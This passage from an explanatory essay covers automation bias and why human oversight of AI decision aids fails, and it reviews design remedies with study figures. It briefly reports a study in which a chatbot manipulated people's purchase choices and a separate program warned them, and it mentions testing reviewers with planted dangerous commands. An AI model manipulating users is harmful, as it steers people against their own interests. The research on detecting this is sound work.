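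Experienced recruiters gained 3.1 percentage points from the AI that was 75% accurate, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4. With the nearly perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points compared with 16.8). This would fit experts keeping to their own judgement whether or not they should, but the differences between these smaller groups could be due to chance.

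### Saved time becomes extra work

The caseworker in the formula is free to spend two minutes on a check, but many reviewers aren't. According to Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Ben Green told the Financial Times that human oversight fails partly because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. The summary gives no figures. An aid could plausibly create such a schedule.

Suppose each case in an office takes ten minutes, so one person handles 48 in an eight-hour day. A new program then prepares the files. Staff now need three minutes to read a file and two to check it against the original documents, which allows 96 cases a day. Those who skip the check can do 160. If the manager bases the target on the fastest staff's output, anyone who checks will complete only 60% of it. The manager sees that shortfall every day, but the errors that the check prevented don't appear in any report.

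The target in this office leaves no time for the check, although nobody decided to abolish it and the manager may even have sent a reminder to do it. The organisation may also have counted that time as a saving when it made the case for buying the program. Doctors and Spanish police officers work under similar pressure.

### The cost of disagreeing

An override often takes more work than an acceptance, as with the extra protective measures in Spain and the supervisor's approval in Allegheny County.

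If an override takes the reviewer extra time *j*, finding an error saves them only *L* − *j*, and checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × (*L* − *j*) > *c*. For the caseworker who bears 60 minutes of the loss, half an hour of paperwork per override doubles the threshold from 6.7% to about 13%. The paperwork discourages checking as well as overriding, since there is little point in looking for errors that are too much trouble to correct.

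Reviewers may also expect more criticism for wrongly overruling a score than for wrongly following it, because they can cite a score they followed but have to defend their own judgement if they overruled it. The judge near Seville cited the score when refusing Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order.

Such hurdles don't stop every override. Allegheny's staff still overrode scores when a fault corrupted them. They had heard the caller's account and could cite it to a supervisor.

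### What an advisory label is worth

Makers and buyers both gain from calling a system advisory. The label can help medical software avoid device regulation in the United States and other systems avoid the EU's high-risk rules. Tesla cited the driver's formal role in rejecting limits on where Autopilot could operate.

Labelling an aid as an adviser also lets its maker take credit for a check that it doesn't have to provide. In the earlier example of missed faults, a maker that sold the aid as a controller would have to defend its 2% miss rate. If it sells the aid as an adviser, it can claim the 0.2% expected with an independent human check, while the buyer pays for the checker and decides how much time they get. The maker then has little reason to find out whether anyone is still checking, and the buyer may assume that the regulator has already considered that question.

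Checking can lapse even when everyone acts in good faith. A company may sincerely design a product as advice and sell it to customers who promise to check its output. But customers buy the product to save time, and they save the most when they don't check.

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security, providing a way to justify adopting flawed algorithms, and helping vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

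This would reverse the usual burden of proof. At present an agency can name a reviewer and leave critics to show, after the harm, that the reviewer was ineffective. One objection is that officials without algorithms also make mistakes, and nobody asks for experimental evidence before they start work. A strict test could block an algorithm that would do better than these officials even with poor oversight, just as a mammography aid can increase the number of cancers found even when readers search less carefully. Green's first step, deciding whether the algorithm is appropriate at all, could include a comparison with unaided staff if the agency has to report how well they do.

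American policy, by contrast, mostly relies on human oversight. Spatola describes the human in the loop as the default safeguard in current public-sector rules, from the White House's national framework to state bills that require human review.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the legal and moral responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

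Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system could detect the water level, but the operators in the control room had no direct reading and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

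Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects to treating those actions as the main cause, because the control room gave the operators wrong information and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

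The threat of blame teaches people little about when to override a machine, because they can be blamed whether they do or not. The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding one, while the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 faced possible criminal charges for failing to. Blame also comes rarely and late, whereas a manager notices a missed target the same day. This may be why fear of blame doesn't keep people checking.

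Operators act as a crumple zone for an organisation when they take the blame for an accident. The organisation then bears less of the cost and has less reason to pay for the time, staff or instruments that checking needs. The Post Office's sub-postmasters are an extreme example, because the courts punished them for errors in a system they had no power to correct.

However, the operator doesn't always take all the blame. A court punished the companies after Buncefield, and the jury in the Benavides case held Tesla partly responsible.

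### Complacency or sensible sampling

Moray and Inagaki, who study how people supervise automation, objected to the term "complacency" in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

The argument rests on how people divide their attention. An operator with several instruments can't watch them all at once, so they look more often at those that change quickly or matter most. A reliable automated system needs only an occasional look. Even an operator who checks it at exactly the right rate will miss some failures that happen between looks. Investigators who know when a failure occurred will then find that the operator wasn't watching at that moment, and may call it complacency.

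The caseworker example shows how misleading this can be. If the aid is wrong 0.6% of the time, it makes six errors in 1,000 cases. After any one of them, an investigator can truthfully report that a two-minute check might have saved 600 minutes. But nobody knew in advance which six cases to check. Checking all 1,000 would have taken 2,000 minutes and saved 1,800, by catching three of the six errors.

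Judging whether someone was complacent therefore requires a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as how often a well-informed operator would have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by the model's measure. That is some evidence against the view that they had adjusted their attention perfectly. But monitoring can be inefficient because people look too often or too seldom, so inefficiency alone doesn't prove complacency.

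The defence that occasional checking is sensible fits some cases much better than others. At Buncefield, supervisors who looked at the screen more often would have seen a frozen number, but they had no flow reading to help them interpret it. An airline pilot with an engine-fire message and a dozen other tasks can fairly claim to be sampling sensibly. A driver with a game open on his phone can't, because looking at the road takes almost no effort and he could die if he doesn't. For reviewers of VioGén scores or loan applications, sampling may be sensible given the hours their employers allow them, so the question becomes whether the employers should have allowed more.

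## Design responses and what tests of them found

Reviewers whose employers give them more time may not spend it checking, so designers have also tried to change how the advice reaches them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most of these attempts into designs that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and designs that show how reliable the system is. A fair test has to include cases where the advice is right, because a design that made people reject all advice would eliminate over-reliance but also make the advice useless.

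### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of advice to make people think. The analysis covered 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In one forcing design, participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to click to see it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds. Some participants instead saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

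| Share choosing the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, an immediate suggestion cut accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. Across all meals, though, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues likewise point out that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023).

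If forcing gains *a* percentage points when an aid is wrong and loses *b* when it is right, it improves overall accuracy only when the aid's error rate is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Here that threshold is 5/24, or about 21%, and many aids err far less often. The estimate is rough because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages. It also weights all errors equally, whereas a hospital could reasonably accept several minor errors to prevent a fatal one.

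The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial judgement to a 30-second wait. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Buyers who choose software by user satisfaction may therefore choose the design that protects users least from the AI's mistakes.

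Asking for a judgement first may bring no benefit when the aid is more accurate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of a written case or after answering it themselves. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored an average of 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. The three-point gap could be due to chance. However, those who consulted it from the start scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial had no planted errors, so it shows little about which order better protects people from bad advice.

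In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, looked at a language model's answer and its sources, and then decided whether to change their own answers. Readers can also use the published counts to compare the physicians' results with what other ways of using the same advice would have achieved.

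| How to settle the 736 answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physician's first answer | 70.8% |
| Physician's final answer | 82.6% |
| Always take the AI's answer | 87.5% |
| Take the AI's answer only when it is right | 94.0% |

The physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI wrongly disagreed with it. But they ended with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI could have corrected them. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong final answers than over-reliance did. Judging each case first may have contributed by committing them to an answer, as it seemed to in the US Army experiments with photographs. This study can't confirm that, because nobody saw the AI's answer first. Nor did anyone reconsider an answer without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

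### Questions and warnings after the advice appears

Some designs show the advice and then make the person answer a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), using the plans that a language model produces before it drafts a document. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. Others had no questions.

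None of the three designs significantly changed how often people accepted a flawed draft, compared with having no questions. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this claim rests on a comparison with the what-if questions, which participants had rated as more helpful. In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions questions were associated with lower odds of a correct judgement than no questions. But that analysis also reverses which tasks were hardest, so right and wrong answers may have been swapped in the coding.

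In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a short warning helped people resist a chatbot that tried to manipulate them as they planned purchases and other choices. The study had 150 participants. Without any protection, people made 71.7% of the choices the chatbot steered them towards. The rate was 53.7% among those who saw a warning from a separate program during the conversation, and 63.0% among those who also had to write a reply to the warning. The 63.0% rate was not significantly below the rate without protection, but it also didn't differ significantly from the rate with the warning alone, so the written reply may have added nothing.

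In Skitka's flight simulation, the word "Verify" accompanied every directive and had no clear effect. A warning that appears only when something looks wrong is more informative, but it requires a detector that can identify the problem. In *AI Watchdog*, the detector's classification of messages as manipulative or not matched the script roughly 80% of the time. People who learn to wait for its warnings will miss the manipulative messages it fails to flag.

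### Explanations and sources

An explanation makes checking more worthwhile if it reduces the time a check takes (*c*) without reducing the chance of finding an error (*d*). In the earlier formula, halving both leaves the incentive to check unchanged. A fluent explanation may do this, since it is quick to read and makes a wrong answer look reasonable.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

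Vasconcelos and colleagues obtained a better result with mazes. Highlighting the AI's suggested path reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and checking the path took much less effort than solving the maze alone. It helped little with easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly themselves. The two papers' results are compatible, because reading an argument for one answer to a law-school question doesn't spare anyone the work of assessing the alternatives. Much professional advice is closer to the law-school question, because an explanation doesn't make it much easier to check.

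Explanations of language-model answers have similar problems. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate how often the model was right. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites other research that found explanations can increase reliance on a model, while sources can help people reject its wrong answers. Explanations and sources can both also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

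Sources help only if readers can tell when the sources don't support the answer. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study to judge whether the sources supported the AI's answer, separately from whether they believed the AI.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept own answer when only the physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
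| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much easier to mislead when a source seemed to support the AI. But such sources were also good evidence that the AI was right. When a source seemed to support the AI and only one of the AI and the physician was right, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases, so switching to its answer was usually the better choice. Even when no source seemed to support it, the AI was right twice as often as the physician, yet physicians then mostly kept their own answers. The 35% comes from only 23 cases, and supportive sources were not assigned at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder in other ways.

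### Showing doubt or withholding advice

A system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can direct people to check those cases. In the meal experiment, one group saw a message stating the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and the people who saw only an explanation. Wording may matter, since *Is That Clear?* cites research in which a language model's first-person statements of uncertainty reduced people's reliance on its answers. Reduced reliance is an improvement only if the model expresses uncertainty mainly when its answers are wrong.

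Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable measures of uncertainty are harder to calculate for language models than for older predictive systems. A confidence display also can't reveal faults the system can't detect. At Buncefield, for example, it would have shown complete confidence in the stuck gauge's incorrect reading of the petrol level.

The system can withhold a doubtful answer instead of displaying it. Suppose an aid is confident in 80% of cases, and is right in 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Someone who follows all of its advice will be right 90% of the time.

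| Person's accuracy on the cases without advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 88% |

Withholding advice helps only if the person does better than the aid on the cases that are hard for the aid. A designer has to measure the person's accuracy on those cases separately, because their average accuracy may come mostly from easy ones. The screen must also show clearly that the system has no advice to give. Otherwise, the design may cause an error of omission, because a person may take the blank space to mean that nothing is wrong.

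Withholding advice also gives people regular practice at deciding alone, a benefit that this calculation omits. That practice may slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. But if the aid improves until it withholds advice in only one case out of 200, people will get little practice and will be left with the hardest cases.

### Criticising an answer instead of proposing one

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that forcing designs make people think for longer but still explain only the machine's choice, with no help on the alternatives. He proposes that systems offer evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without recommending any. This resembles the suggestion that a flight-planning system should display the best route on each side of a storm.

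Another approach is to let the person do the work and have the system flag mistakes. Guerlain and colleagues (1999) tested such a system with blood-bank technologists, who identify antibodies in a patient's blood to make transfusions safe. The technologists worked through each case on a screen, and the program alerted them to steps or conclusions that conflicted with its rules. They made fewer errors than technologists without these alerts. They also did no worse on a case that the program's knowledge didn't adequately cover, presumably because they had done the analysis themselves. That is encouraging, but one such case can't show how well the approach would work with other gaps in a program's knowledge.

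The customised GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues also acted as a critic. When doctors answered first, it summarised where it agreed and disagreed with them and commented on both sets of reasoning. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same written cases with ordinary GPT-4 and found almost no benefit, which suggests the customised design helped. However, 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience may account for some of the improvement.

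GPT-4, serving as the critic, was less independent than its designers intended. Doctors pasted in the case and their own answers, and GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. A person's answer can therefore influence a language model's output, much as automated advice influences people. In this case the software can simply have the model record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

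A critic also takes more of the user's time than a system that supplies answers, because the user still does all the original work. Doctors who answered first spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, although that difference could be due to chance. An organisation that bought AI to save labour may be unwilling to accept the extra time. Users may also become careless if they expect the critic to catch their mistakes, and the critic, meant as a backup, would then again be the main check.

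### Letting people meet failures

People who rarely see a system fail have little reason to keep checking it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some participants experience an aid's wrong diagnoses during training on a simulated industrial process. In the later test, these participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants and could not show how long the effect would last in a job where the next failure might be years away.

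Airport security software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was not real. Screeners therefore see far more threats during ordinary work than passengers carry, and the employer can count how many of the inserted threats each screener finds.

The same method could measure how often people catch an AI's errors, which an override rate can't do. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in one case in 1,000 and a reviewer handles 100 cases a day. The reviewer will see a real error about every ten working days. Planting errors in another 2% of cases adds two a day, or 100 in ten weeks. If the reviewer catches 80 of those 100, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 71% and 87%.

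Finding or missing a planted error needs to have some consequence for the reviewer, since finding one prevents no real harm. If 2% of files contain planted errors, the caseworker whose two-minute check finds half of all errors will find one planted error per 100 files on average, after 200 minutes of checking. The planted errors alone would therefore justify checking only if finding one were worth at least that much work to the caseworker. Feedback may be enough where a check takes seconds, as it does for a baggage screener, who has to look at the image anyway. For longer checks, the employer would probably also have to lower the caseload.

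Planted errors must also resemble real ones, or a high catch rate will give false reassurance. The software must remove them before they can do harm, as it did when Anthropic inserted dangerous commands that could never run. Exposure to failures does not help people who have nothing to check the system's output against, like the supervisors at Buncefield.

### Choosing how much to automate

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but it left people less aware of the situation and made performance worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once a system went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, which is the boundary between the second and third stages of the four-stage model described at the start.

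In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the biased AI only flagged a feature of the case.

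This was an online exercise, so the effect may differ in a busy call centre. Flags may also help less than recommendations when the AI is right, because people can disregard correct flags as well as incorrect ones. As with cognitive forcing, the better choice depends on whether the system's error rate is above or below a break-even point. If recommendations do two percentage points better than flags when the system is right and 30 points worse when it is wrong, they are better overall only if the system is wrong in fewer than one case in 16.

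Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often automate a decision when they mean to support it. They recommend using less automation where people need to stay engaged and adding deliberate pauses or questions. They report no experiment, and they accept that high automation may suit urgent or low-stakes decisions. In collision avoidance, for example, a pilot with 20 seconds to act needs an instruction more than a balanced list of evidence.

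### Approving advice as if people will always follow it

All these designs try to keep the human check working. A regulator could instead assume there won't be one, and test an advisory system as if people carried out every recommendation and never looked for anything the system hadn't flagged. The maker could then no longer rely on a check that the buyer might not provide.

In the earlier example, an aid missed 2% of faults, and an independent human check was supposed to reduce this to 0.2%. If the owner needs 0.2%, the aid would have to achieve it alone under this rule. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 2% takes about 150 faults without a miss, and showing one below 0.2% takes about 1,500. A screening programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women would have to screen 30,000 women to find 150 cancers and 300,000 to find 1,500. The MASAI trial had about 106,000 women. A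 maker could test the system on stored images with a higher proportion of cancers, but this would not show how it performs on the ordinary mix of patients.

The rule would also exclude some useful aids. The AI in Chanda's study was right 87.5% of the time, so it would fail a test that required 90% accuracy, yet it helped physicians improve their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Older mammography software would fail by much more. If each of its false marks led to a recall, the programme would recall most healthy women. Given that software's poor record, blocking it might have done little harm, but the same rule would also block an aid that people use well.

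Full compliance with automated advice can produce better results than partial compliance. Chanda's physicians would have done better if they had always followed the AI, and pilots would probably be safer if they followed TCAS more reliably. A regulator that tested these systems only under full compliance would have overestimated their benefit, so regulators also need evidence from people using a system under ordinary conditions.

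A less costly version would give credit only for human checks that have been shown to work in tests. The fuel storage standard already limits the credit for an operator's response to an alarm in this way. For other systems, testers could plant errors and measure how often people catch them. If people catch 39% of what the aid misses, as the radiologists did in the eye-tracking study, a 2% miss rate falls to about 1.2%, and the maker could claim 1.2% but not 0.2%. The tests would need repeating, since people may catch fewer errors as they get used to the aid.

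For some systems, a regulator would lose little by assuming that human reviewers catch nothing the software misses. Anthropic's testers, for example, stopped hardly any of the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed. The regulator would lose much more by assuming this in breast screening, where a radiologist can still find many of the cancers that the software doesn't mark.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
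|---|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | People adopt an answer before forming their own | They may then reject good advice |
| Questions or warnings | People accept advice too quickly | Mixed results, and warnings need a good detector |
| Explanations and sources | Checking takes too long | They can make wrong answers more convincing |
| Showing doubt or withholding advice | People can't tell which outputs need checking | Confident errors get through |
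| Criticising the person's answer | A proposed answer narrows what people consider | The person still does all the work |
| Failures in training and planted errors | Real errors are too rare to keep people checking | Extra work, and planted errors may be too easy |
| Less automation | The system takes over the choice of action | Slower or poorer routine performance |
| Driver monitoring | Attention drifts during long periods without trouble | A camera can't tell what the driver is thinking |
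| Accountability | Someone else bears most of the loss | Little effect on professional pilots |
| Automatic protection | People can't respond reliably in time | It can fail unnoticed or become the routine control |
| Staged handover | Authority shifts without evidence | Early stages are too small to reveal rare errors |
| Approval as if people always follow the advice | Makers take credit for checks that nobody makes | Larger trials, and the loss of some useful aids |
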